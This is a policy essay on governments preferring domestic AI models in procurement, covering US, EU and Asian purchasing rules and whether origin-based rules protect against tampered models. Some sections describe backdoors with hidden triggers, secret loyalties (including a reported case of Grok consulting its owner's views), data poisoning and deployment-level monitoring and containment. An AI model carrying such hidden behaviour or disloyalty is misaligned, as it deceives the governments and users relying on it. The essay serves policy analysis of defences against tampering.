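# National preference for domestic AI models in government purchasing: effects on security assurance and on the spread of safety practices

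## What it means for a government to prefer domestic AI models

A government has a national preference when its purchasing rules or habits favour domestic suppliers or exclude foreign ones. Many governments now apply such a preference to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Officials already use these systems often. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and lists intelligence analysis, software development and military operations among the uses.

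The preference usually accompanies a wider policy called sovereign AI, in which a state tries to bring some or all of the models, computing power, data and operation of AI under its own control. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) lists Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates among the governments backing their own models. A state can adopt one policy without the other. It can pay for a national supercomputer and still buy American models, or it can ban a Chinese supplier without having a domestic model to replace it.

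### What the government buys

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the developer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

With a hosted service, the weights stay with the supplier. Officials send questions to the supplier's computers and get answers back, and the supplier can change or withdraw the model. With a licensed model, the supplier installs a copy on machines run by the government or a trusted contractor, sometimes in an air-gapped facility, which has no connection to outside networks. The government decides who has access to the machines, but the licence may forbid it to inspect or retrain the model. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone with the hardware can run, inspect or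 alter it.

How much a government can check depends on the kind of access it gets to a model. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what technology companies sell to governments under the label of sovereignty. It found that OpenAI's country partnerships may widen local access to its models but do not let the partner inspect or modify them. Open weights allow both, but the training data normally stay private unless the developer releases a fully open-source model, so a ministry can have all of a model's weights and still not know what data it was trained on.

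After a government buys a domestic model, updates, further training on user feedback and links to outside services can gradually introduce foreign dependence, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI*.

### What "domestic" can refer to

People may call a model domestic because of who owns it, where it was trained, what data it was trained on, which chips it runs on, which data centre hosts it, or which country's law binds the supplier. They may also be referring to the origin of its base model, the existing model that a developer trained further to make this one. These criteria seldom all give the same country.

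Taiwan's government put $7.4 million into a model called TAIDE, partly to counter the influence of Chinese chatbots. Chavez recounts that its developers took the American company Meta's open Llama models and trained them further on Taiwanese government and media text. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained its first version from scratch, then built the second on Llama and the third on Google's Gemma. Both are national models in ownership and purpose, although TAIDE and the later versions of SEA-LION are built on American base models.

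South Korea used a much stricter definition, which excluded even a model that a Korean company had built in Korea. For its national model project, the science ministry required teams to train a model from scratch, starting from fresh weights, and to keep it free of outside licences that could limit the state's control. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver Cloud, an arm of one of the country's largest internet companies. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reported that Naver had used open-source encoders, which convert images and sound into a form a language model can process, without resetting and retraining their weights. Asia Business Daily reported that the vision encoder and its weights came from a Chinese model.

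The owner, operator and technology of a cloud service can also come from different countries. In April the European Commission (2026), the European Union's executive, awarded four contracts for "sovereign" cloud services. One winning group met the minimum standard even though it works partly in an environment built on Google Cloud technology but operated only by EU companies.

Chips are the hardest layer to source domestically. All the smaller sovereignty companies that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed had notable foreign dependencies, often on chips designed by the American firm Nvidia. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* states that its top grade, which allows no critical dependence on non-EU suppliers, is not relevant today because of such dependence on foreign chips.

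The relevant sense of "domestic" depends on what the buyer is worried about. Governing law affects whether a foreign court can demand files. A buyer who fears hidden behaviour in the model has more reason to ask about the base model and the training data, and moving the model to a domestic data centre changes neither.

### Forms of preference

National preference comes in several forms, here in rough order of strength.

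| Form | What it does to foreign suppliers |
|---|---|
| Ban on named suppliers | Excludes those firms; others from the same country may still bid |
| Ban on suppliers from named states | Excludes every firm from those states; other foreign firms compete as before |
| Scoring advantage for domestic bids | Excludes nobody, but every foreign bid starts behind |
| Domestic-only requirement | Excludes every foreign firm |
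| State-funded national model | Creates a domestic rival at public expense |

The order of the middle forms is debatable. A Chinese firm would much rather face a scoring rule than a ban on Chinese suppliers. The scoring rule ranks higher here because it disadvantages all foreign firms, including those from allied countries, whereas a government may ban a rival state's firms because it distrusts that state, without particularly favoring its own industry. The last form is not strictly a purchasing rule, but it belongs on the scale because a government that has paid for a national model has an ongoing reason to use it.

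Governments also combine thresholds and scoring advantages in the same tender. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), written for the cloud tender, grades each bidder from 0 to 4 on eight objectives. A bidder that falls below the minimum on any objective is excluded. The remaining bidders receive a sovereignty score, which counts towards the quality mark of the bid.

South Korea's project is state-funded. It began in June 2025 with five teams. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that it aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry plans to pick two finalists in February 2027, and a separate programme for frontier models, the most capable of their time, is due to start a month later with 4.7 trillion won. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign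 model project* (Lee, 2026) describes uncertainty over how the government will divide the work between the project and this programme.

### The goals inside "sovereignty"

Governments give many reasons for wanting domestic AI, and most of them fall under the word "sovereignty". *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (Carnegie Endowment and Stanford, 2026), from the organisers of a June 2026 workshop, calls the idea "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". The reasons include at least six distinct goals.

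Three of them correspond to a standard division in information security. Protection from tampering, or integrity, means that nobody has secretly changed the model or the data and systems behind it. Confidentiality concerns who can read what officials type into it. Continuity of supply, or availability, concerns whether the service will still be there next month. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market incentives take care of availability fairly well and that confidentiality is getting some attention, but that companies and governments have both given integrity too little.

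The remaining goals are legal control, industry and language. A government may want its suppliers to answer to its own courts and not to foreign laws that apply across borders, such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. It may want to build up its own AI companies and keep its engineers in the country. Or it may want a model that handles its languages and history properly, which Chavez found to be the aim most often stated for the state-backed models.

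A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. In 2023 Taiwan's national academy released a test version of a Chinese-language model that, when a user asked about National Day, gave 1 October, the date of China's national day rather than Taiwan's. The model was domestic and nobody had sabotaged it. The developers attributed such mistakes to unexpected uses and to models' ordinary tendency to make things up, and Chavez thinks training data from China probably made them worse. Conversely, a foreign government may be able to switch off a foreign model that nobody has tampered with. When the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American developer Anthropic, the main reaction abroad was alarm at American control over a "kill switch", according to Carnegie Endowment and Stanford.

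Only one of the six goals, protection from tampering, concerns security against sabotage and backdoors. A policy could be well worth having for the other five goals even if it did nothing to prevent tampering.

The Commission's sovereignty score is one example of how these goals are combined in practice. Supply chain carries 20% of the weight; strategic, operational and technological sovereignty carry 15% each; law, data and AI, and security and compliance carry 10% each; and environmental sustainability carries 5%. The Commission multiplies the share of available points a bidder earns on each objective by that objective's weight, then adds the results. A bidder with no points for security and compliance therefore loses as much of the score as one with half the points for supply chain. The Commission gave security and compliance a low weight because the tender already contained security safeguards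 elsewhere. Some supply-chain criteria, such as the right to audit subcontractors, also bear on tampering. Even so, a high sovereignty score does not measure whether anyone has interfered with a model.

### Sabotage, backdoors and secret loyalties

Sabotage is deliberate damage to a model's behaviour or reliability by an insider, a supplier or an outside attacker. Banerjee and Aarne use the word only for attacks that make a model less capable, and they expect routine performance tests to catch most of these.

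A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. In one of Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical cases, a military drone works normally until it detects a certain visual marker on the battlefield, and then fails to engage the target. The drone passes its tests unless the testers happen to show it the marker.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations, with no trigger needed. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call that party the principal, which could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that made the model. They also apply the term to triggered behaviour that serves a specific principal, but the narrower sense better distinguishes loyalties from backdoors. Their summary, *A Research Agenda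 for Secret Loyalties*, gives a mild illustration of what such behaviour might look like. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to be consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Grok would have counted as a domestic product for an American agency, and xAI said that it had not intended this behaviour.

### Two ways of being sure

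Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system does what it should and nothing hidden. Suppose a ministry wants an AI coding assistant. It might choose a local company because it knows the owners, the staff hold security clearances and the directors are subject to the country's courts. This is origin-based assurance, which means trusting a product because of who made it, where, and under whose law. Or the ministry might ask every bidder, local or foreign, for records of the training data, have outside specialists search the model for hidden behaviour, and then check that the installed weights have the same digital fingerprint as the copy the specialists tested. This is evidence-based assurance, which relies on tests, records and inspections, regardless of who made the product.

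Domestic origin can help a government gather evidence about a model's security, because it may be easier to get records from a company that the government's own courts can compel. It becomes a problem when the government relies on domestic origin instead of collecting that evidence.

Real schemes tend to contain some of each. Under the Commission's framework, bidders answer questions about where their software comes from and who finances them, and also about certificates, access logs and independent audits. According to the Commission's guidance, the tender relied on bidders' own declarations, which took considerable effort to evaluate. In Korea, ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Few AI buyers see records this revealing, but the experts were judging how the teams had developed their models, how capable the technology was and whether it was original.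 Evidence in a log that a model is Korean doesn't prove that nobody tampered with it, though another reviewer might use the same log to check.

### Safety practices and how they spread

National preference may also affect how carefully developers elsewhere build their models. Leading developers manage severe risks through frontier safety practices, which include testing models for dangerous capabilities, publishing the thresholds at which they would act, giving outside testers access, guarding model weights against theft and reporting incidents. Government AI security institutes, such as the UK's AISI and the US CAISI, do some of the outside testing.

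Norm diffusion is the spread of a practice from one country or firm to others. Public money is one possible route, since a government can attach conditions to what it buys or funds. The Korean contest did this in a small way by basing ten of the 100 points in its first round on national benchmarks that covered safety along with mathematics, reasoning, long texts and reliability. A government that turns away from foreign models might set such conditions for its own developers, or it might lose contact with the companies and testers who could have taught it what to demand. There is some reason to worry about this loss of contact. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford observe that large cross-border dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or agents out of control, have not been central to debates about sovereignty, although they think this could change as powerful models spread.

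Two questions therefore need separate answers. Does preferring domestic models make a government more or less sure that the model it buys is free of sabotage and backdoors? And does it help or hinder the spread of frontier safety practices between countries?

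## How governments write the preference into purchasing rules

Many of the detailed rules on the origin of AI models come from the United States, and they are inconsistent. The White House has told agencies in general terms to favour American AI. Congress has banned one Chinese developer and its parent company from defence systems. The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts other federal agencies buy through, spent much of 2026 redrafting a clause on the models its contractors may use.

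### The White House memo

The general instruction is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to maximise their use of AI products and services developed and produced in the United States. The memo followed a January 2025 executive order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Briefing Papers, 2025). These aims are too broad for an official to tell how much the preference is meant to keep out tampered models and how much it is meant to help American companies.

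The phrase "developed and produced in the United States" also leaves open most questions about what makes a model domestic. GSA copied the phrase into its first draft clause as the definition of an American AI system. The draft did not define it further, as the law firm Burr & Forman pointed out in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Later White House guidance, mainly about political bias in models, lets agencies ask vendors about training or development outside the country, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. An agency that asks might at least learn that the base model is foreign.

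### What section 1532 bans and what it leaves open

Congress was more specific in section 1532 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025 and deals with AI from rival states. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

The section required the Secretary of Defense to order, within 30 days, the "exclusion and removal" from the department's systems of any AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The requirement also covered AI from DeepSeek's parent, High Flyer, and from any developer that High Flyer owned, funded or supported, or in which it held at least 20%. For AI from other companies linked to rival states, the Secretary had only to "consider issuing" removal guidance by the same deadline, and only where the Secretary determined that the AI posed a risk to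 national security.

The act calls these other developers "covered artificial intelligence companies". A developer qualifies if it appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list. It also qualifies if it is domiciled in a covered nation (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea), or if such a nation has unmitigated ownership, control or influence over it. Most Chinese AI developers probably qualify, but under this section that has no effect until the Secretary issues the guidance.

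The same distinction applies to contractors, who may not use DeepSeek's or High Flyer's AI to perform a Pentagon contract but may use AI from the other companies unless the Secretary has issued guidance against it.

Section 1532 bans DeepSeek and High Flyer but requires the Secretary only to consider issuing guidance on other companies from covered nations. Several summaries don't make this distinction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the section as a prohibition on systems from covered nations as well as on DeepSeek and High Flyer. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's briefing, puts both groups under a single definition of "Covered AI". A contractor who relied on either would think that Congress had banned every Chinese model. No guidance on the other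 companies appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the Secretary has issued any.

The mandatory ban depends on who developed a model, regardless of what anyone has found inside it. It appears to cover the versions of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained further and released in early 2025, even though their base model is American. A DeepSeek model that passed every available test for hidden behaviour would still be illegal on the department's systems without a waiver. The Secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, testing and analysis, military and intelligence operations, and mission-critical functions, so the department can still study models it may not otherwise use.

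Two other sections of the act take a more evidence-based approach and do not depend on where a model comes from. According to the Congressional Research Service, one orders a department-wide security policy for AI, covering risks such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). The other sets up a team to write standards for testing and assessing models.

The Pentagon also has an older power aimed at sabotage. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a memo to its contracting officers, sets out the procedure. When buying for intelligence, weapons and other national security systems, senior officials can act against a "supply chain risk", meaning the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or insert an unwanted function. They first need an intelligence risk assessment and a written finding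 that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and they must notify Congress. The definition does not mention the supplier's nationality. Officials have to do far more under this procedure than under a list of banned companies, which may be one reason legislators favor lists.

### GSA's clause, from ban to preference

GSA's contracts also cover civilian agencies, so its clause affects many more buyers. GSA published three versions of the clause (552.239-7001) in 2026.

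The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the strictest. It required that contractors and their AI suppliers "must use only American AI Systems" and prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". It made no distinction between allies and rivals, so it barred French and Canadian components as well as Chinese ones. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that industry objected to the inclusion of open-source data and research. It is hard to see which models would have met the draft's terms if read literally, since American developers also use methods and software from abroad.

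Being American did not guarantee a supplier access to the government either. Shortly before GSA released the draft, all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman trace the order to a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes".

On 17 June GSA published a much softer draft, limited to large language models that process government data. It required contractors to "maximize the use of" models that met certain criteria, which Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, set out:

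- A company incorporated in the United States and subject to its law develops, manages and operates the model.
- No foreign government can compel disclosure of government data, or of operational details that could compromise the model's integrity or security.
- No entity under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government has developed or operates the core model, the data storage or the components that generate output. The draft took its list of adversaries, which includes China, from Commerce Department regulations.

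Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, were acceptable if they introduced no security risk or foreign control. GSA had moved from requiring domestic models to favoring them and treating a few named states with much greater suspicion.

The rule on compelled disclosure is partly meant to protect confidentiality. The rule on who developed the core model is aimed more at tampering, because it excludes the developers that the US government thinks most likely to plant something in a model. But it covers only one kind of saboteur. A model sabotaged by an employee of an American laboratory acting alone, or by an outsider who had secretly broken into one, could still meet the criteria.

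GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership but called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that obligations should depend on the data involved, not on who made the model. That is reasonable if the concern is leaks, but less persuasive for backdoors, because a model's developer could have planted one without ever seeing the government's data.

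GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from the agency's standing regulations that works as policy straight away. It lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

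The final clause still sets requirements for a model's origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but it relaxes them for some open models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the clause now defines a fully open model as one whose architecture, parameters, code and training, validation and testing data are all public. The main contractor does not have to pass the origin requirements down the supply chain for fully open models or open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models, because their training code and data are not public.

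GSA's exception to the origin rule is a small step towards evidence-based assurance, because it covers the models that outsiders can inspect the most. But it applies whether or not anyone has inspected the model.

Other parts of the clause let the government gather evidence about every model, including American ones. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses. Contractors have seven days to report any change that materially weakens safety guardrails, and the drafts also required them to report changes made to satisfy foreign law. The clause does not name hidden behaviour as a test subject, but an agency could add it.

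### One model under each rule

Suppose an American company downloads Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It trains the model further in Virginia on American documents and runs the result on its own servers. It then offers the model to the Pentagon and, through a GSA contract, to a civilian agency.

Section 1532's mandatory ban does not apply to Qwen, because neither DeepSeek nor a High Flyer company developed it. Its developer, Alibaba, does count as a covered AI company because it is on the 1260H list, which the Pentagon updated on 8 June 2026, as Inside Government Contracts reported. Alibaba sued, and on 5 July a court temporarily suspended one consequence of the listing, a rule about lobbyists. The Department of Defense instructed contracting officers in a memo to keep treating Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes. If Alibaba were later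 removed from the list, the Pentagon could still examine whether it met another criterion for a covered AI company, such as being domiciled in China.

So the Pentagon contractor may use the model unless the Secretary has issued guidance against Alibaba's AI. Even then, the parties could argue over who developed the model. The act's ban on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer extends to "successor" AI, but the paragraph on other companies does not include that word. The contractor could claim that the fine-tuned model is its own work, and the Pentagon could reply that most of what the model can do came from Alibaba. An earlier version of the memo from the Department of Defense (2026) records a separate prohibition on contracts with listed Chinese military companies, but the contract here is with an American firm.

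GSA's March draft has the simplest rule. The contractor may not use the model because a non-American entity developed its base model, no matter how much training took place in Virginia.

The contractor has better arguments under the June draft, because it is an American company, it operates the model itself, and Alibaba never sees the government's data. But Alibaba trained the base model, which is hard to describe as an incidental component. If Alibaba is under the influence or control of the Chinese government, the model fails the criterion on the core model and does not qualify. The clause requires the contractor to "maximize the use of" models that qualify, which probably rules out the bid where a suitable American model exists. The outcome is less clear where none exists, because a duty to maximise is weaker than a ban.

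| Rule | May the contractor use the model? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 | Yes, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against Alibaba's AI | Guidance, and perhaps who counts as the developer |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | No | A non-American entity developed a component |
| GSA draft, June 2026 | Probably not, if a qualifying model is available | Alibaba's ties to the Chinese government, and how strictly GSA reads "maximize" |

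The final clause does not help the contractor much. Qwen fits the clause's definition of an open-weight model, so the exception for fully open models does not apply. Alibaba does not handle government data here, so it is hardly a subcontractor to whom the contractor could pass the duties. The contractor remains responsible for them.

The two GSA drafts would have treated a French base model differently. The March draft would have excluded it, just as it would have excluded Qwen. Under the June draft, the model would not have raised concerns about an adversary government, but the contractor would still have had to explain why it was not using a fully American model.

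None of these answers requires examining the weights. A contractor that spent a year searching its copy of Qwen for backdoors and found none would get the same result under each of the three rules as a competitor that never checked its copy. This is a serious drawback if tests can tell a clean model from a tampered one. If they can't, a rule about who trained the model may be one of the few precautions available.

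### Europe and Asia

European governments express the preference through partnerships and rules for cloud services. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with the French model developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP to supply AI for public administration. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral's models run on SAP's infrastructure in European data centres, and that a board of European nationals oversees the system. These conditions mostly affect legal control, confidentiality and continuity of supply. They could also help with assurance if the board demanded training records or independent tests.

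The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set "sovereignty" requirements for the cloud providers that public bodies may use, according to Inside Government Contracts. The act would apply the approach of the Commission's own cloud tender much more widely. Its requirements would cover the cloud provider, and a European provider can host a model from anywhere.

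China's Government Procurement Law has required public bodies since 2003 to buy domestic goods, works and services, with exceptions for things they cannot reasonably get in China. The National Security Law of 2015 added the aim of making core information technology "secure and controllable". In December 2023 the finance and industry ministries issued purchasing standards that made government buyers require, for office computers and servers, processors and operating systems that a state testing centre had approved as safe and reliable. The centre's first list covered processors, operating systems and databases, but not language models. Every product on it came from a Chinese company, though some of the processors used American or British instruction sets. This is nominally evidence-based assurance, because a laboratory evaluates each product, but an outsider cannot tell whether foreign products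 failed the evaluation or never had a chance of passing it.

South Korea attached its strictest origin rules to public funding rather than to purchasing, by requiring teams in its national model project to train their models from scratch. Other governments in the region mix domestic and foreign suppliers. Lu and colleagues report that Vietnam is combining domestic platforms and a national cloud with foreign partners, including Nvidia, Japan's NTT Data, China's Huawei and the Canadian research institute Mila. Australia signed a 12-month agreement with OpenAI.

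Few countries could apply a strict domestic-only rule. Two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Their sources include the Sovereign AI Index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They conclude that smaller states can realistically control where a model runs, how officials use it and what happens to the data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

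It is harder to establish how officials apply these rules than what the rules require. Lu and colleagues point out that governments often keep the details of their AI contracts confidential and have probably made more purchases than the public record shows.

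## Four views on whether buying domestic makes AI safer

People who argue about these rules mostly hold one of four views on how a government should protect itself from a tampered model. It can buy from its own country's suppliers, judge every model on the evidence, buy from a trusted group of countries, or take models from almost anywhere and control how they run. The views overlap, and the Czech cyber security agency drew on three of them in two warnings issued eight weeks apart. Few of the people quoted below were thinking mainly about backdoors, and many worried more about leaked data or lost access, so their arguments sometimes need extending to cover sabotage.

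### Buy from domestic suppliers

The case for buying domestic rests on the government's power over the supplier. A government can run background checks on a domestic developer's staff, make the company hand over records, and prosecute an engineer who plants a backdoor. It would need another government's help to do most of this with a foreign company.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, covers AI in defence and intelligence. It shows how far a government can go with suppliers it has power over. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memo's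 policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

The memo also gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect America's most advanced AI. The partners may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, and stage joint attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. The memo does not require agencies to buy American, and it encourages them to adapt open-source models. But a government is unlikely to vet a foreign laboratory's staff or guard its data centres.

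A rival state has the same kind of power over its own companies. NÚKIB's *Warning* (2025), from the Czech National Cyber and Information Security Agency, describes the Chinese laws that grant this power. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and keep it confidential. Rules from 2021 forbid technology manufacturers to tell foreigners about a security flaw and give them two days to report it to the industry ministry, which passes it on to the Ministry of State Security. The warning concerns data sent to China and equipment managed from there, and it does not discuss AI backdoors. Still, a state that can order a company to hand over files in secret could probably order it to alter a model in secret too.

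John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the US House committee on China, supported a 2025 bill called the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban Chinese AI from federal agencies. "Hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government," he said, according to SecurityWeek. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's top Democrat, said that such systems "simply do not belong on government devices", SC Media reported. Under the bill, a company could have its system removed from the banned list by proving that it did not use an adversary's technology, so removal would also depend on origin.

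NÚKIB makes the more practical argument that most states, including the Czech Republic, cannot regularly and effectively verify the security of technology products, especially when the manufacturer manages them remotely. The products are too complex to assess by inspection alone, so buyers must also consider whether they trust the manufacturer and the legal system it works under. This argument would hold even if nobody had ever found a backdoor in a Chinese model, because it depends only on buyers' limited ability to check the products.

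Supporters of buying domestic say less about safety practices in other countries. Their argument implies that good practices spread within a country first, as the government writes them into contracts and works with developers on security. Other countries would get them mainly through alliances. In its memo, for instance, the White House asks the State Department for a strategy to engage allies and share findings about threats from foreign AI.

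### Judge the evidence, whatever the supplier's nationality

On the second view, a supplier's address says little about what is in the weights. Banerjee and Aarne worry that attackers will compromise American models, for example through an insider or by planting text where a developer will collect it as training data. They propose four layers of defence:

- Developers secure the systems on which they build and run the model, with strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and programmes to catch disloyal staff.
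- They filter the training data for poisoned text and keep records of where it came from.
- Auditors test the finished model's behaviour and search its weights for malicious patterns.
- Whoever runs the model monitors it in use and blocks harmful actions, in case the other layers have failed.

None of this depends on the developer's nationality. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four layers underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for them unprompted. They want US intelligence agencies to test laboratories' security by attacking it, private security firms to try to poison frontier models, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance. They don't oppose buying American, and they want the United States to keep its lead, but their proposals would make little sense if American origin were enough to make a model safe.

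Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a company that sells software security tools, argues that buyers should worry about "every model whose lineage we can't understand", whatever country it comes from. It recalls a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a machine can run. Someone had altered the compiler to insert a backdoor into every program it compiled, including later versions of itself, and reading the source code would not have revealed it. A domestic model built on a tampered base model might inherit a flaw in a similar way, and the company that built it might never know. Semgrep wants independent auditors who can check the data and the training as well as the finished product.

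A model's origin can be hard to establish. BSA's *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) gives the view of a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers routinely train open models further or distil them, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The documentation often omits this ancestry, which BSA calls "hidden lineage". Tracing it could require forensic analysis of the weights and still not produce a definite answer. BSA asked GSA to allow foreign open-weight models that meet the applicable security and data protection safeguards.

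BSA would replace origin rules with far less than Banerjee and Aarne would. BSA says that existing purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the federal scheme for approving cloud services, already cover security. It also asked GSA to drop the duty to disclose changes made to a model to satisfy foreign regulations. Banerjee and Aarne want extensive new testing and record-keeping. A government that dropped its origin rules on BSA's advice alone could end up with less assurance, because it would lose one safeguard without adding another.

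Semgrep also admits that nobody has reliable tools for detecting tampering in a model. This is a problem for a view that relies on evidence, and it explains why Semgrep, like Banerjee and Aarne, puts so much weight on records of how a developer made the model. If the training process is well documented, a buyer may be able to trust it even without a reliable test of the finished model.

On this view, safety practices would spread through trade. If a government demands the same records from every bidder, foreign developers that want the contract have a reason to keep them. A ban on the developer's country removes that reason, because a Chinese company barred from American contracts can't win them by being more careful.

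### Buy from a trusted group of countries

For critical infrastructure especially, NÚKIB advised using only manufacturers from countries whose political, legal or business environment is the same as or similar to the Czech Republic's. It did not recommend buying only domestic models, which is not an option for most countries.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) compare four options for mid-sized economies and recommend that they build frontier models together. Importing closed models costs little at first, but the supplier can cut off the service. Open models are also cheap, but they trail the frontier. A national champion is expensive, duplicates what neighbouring countries are building and still falls behind. They project that one leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and conclude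 that only a multinational partnership would be both competitive and affordable.

They also cite the risk of tampering. A foreign company that rents out computing power could insert vulnerabilities or manipulate a model's behaviour, so they say the partnership should rely as little as possible on computing power that outsiders own or host.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) also argue, in *Access is Not Safety*, that a country that only buys access has no say in many of the decisions that affect safety, but would have a say as a member of a partnership. Developers make these decisions during training and testing, such as whether to reward a model for honesty and how to avoid reinforcing bad behaviour. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would favour safety only if its members chose to.

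It would also cost roughly $500 billion over four years, according to *The Moonshot* by Leicht (2026), a self-described sceptic about such projects. More than half would go on about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. No single middle power could pay for the project, and the United States could tempt members away with investment or exemptions from export controls. Leicht argues that if frontier AI proves decisive and American supply unreliable, any smaller sovereign project is "sovereignty theatre". Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* also argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars are unlikely to change the strategic balance. But Leicht does not think every country should rush to build, and in *Import Imperatives* recommends combining modest domestic models with a variety of import deals.

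Supporters disagree about who should lead the group. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on Canadian hopes of leading one. It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the June 2026 G7 summit. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes a closer form of dependence, in which a country commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. Chatham House considers this the most coherent route for many middle powers.

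These arrangements would provide different kinds of assurance. Members of a middle-power partnership would jointly own the developer and could demand its records. In a group led by the United States, most members would rely on American companies that their own courts cannot easily compel, and on the US government to supervise those companies.

Abecassis and colleagues expect a partnership to spread safety practices through competition for staff. Researchers who care about responsible development would want to work there, and other developers would have to improve to keep them, in what the Blueprint calls a "race-to-the-top". Member states would also have more say over international rules. A coalition could also use its purchasing power, since a large developer can ignore one small country's demand for a safety test more easily than the same demand from twenty. Carnegie Endowment and Stanford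 suggest that middle powers could agree on common standards for buying AI, though they expect this to be hard to organise and think the United States might oppose it.

### Control the deployment

The fourth view is that a government can make a model safe enough by controlling where it runs and what it can reach. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent states need the capacity to "evaluate, contain and operate" whatever models they can get, more than the capacity to train their own. A ministry would run an open-weight model on national infrastructure and give it access only to the accounts its task requires. It would divide the network to limit the spread of problems, keep the power to withdraw permissions, and log enough activity to notice when a process goes wrong. These controls would make it hard for a model with a secret loyalty to a foreign state to act on that loyalty. For example,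 the model could not send documents abroad without an outside connection.

National infrastructure for running models is attractive partly because of its price. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Independent testing and skilled staff would add tens of millions a year. They also advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and to store the weights of an open model locally as a fallback.

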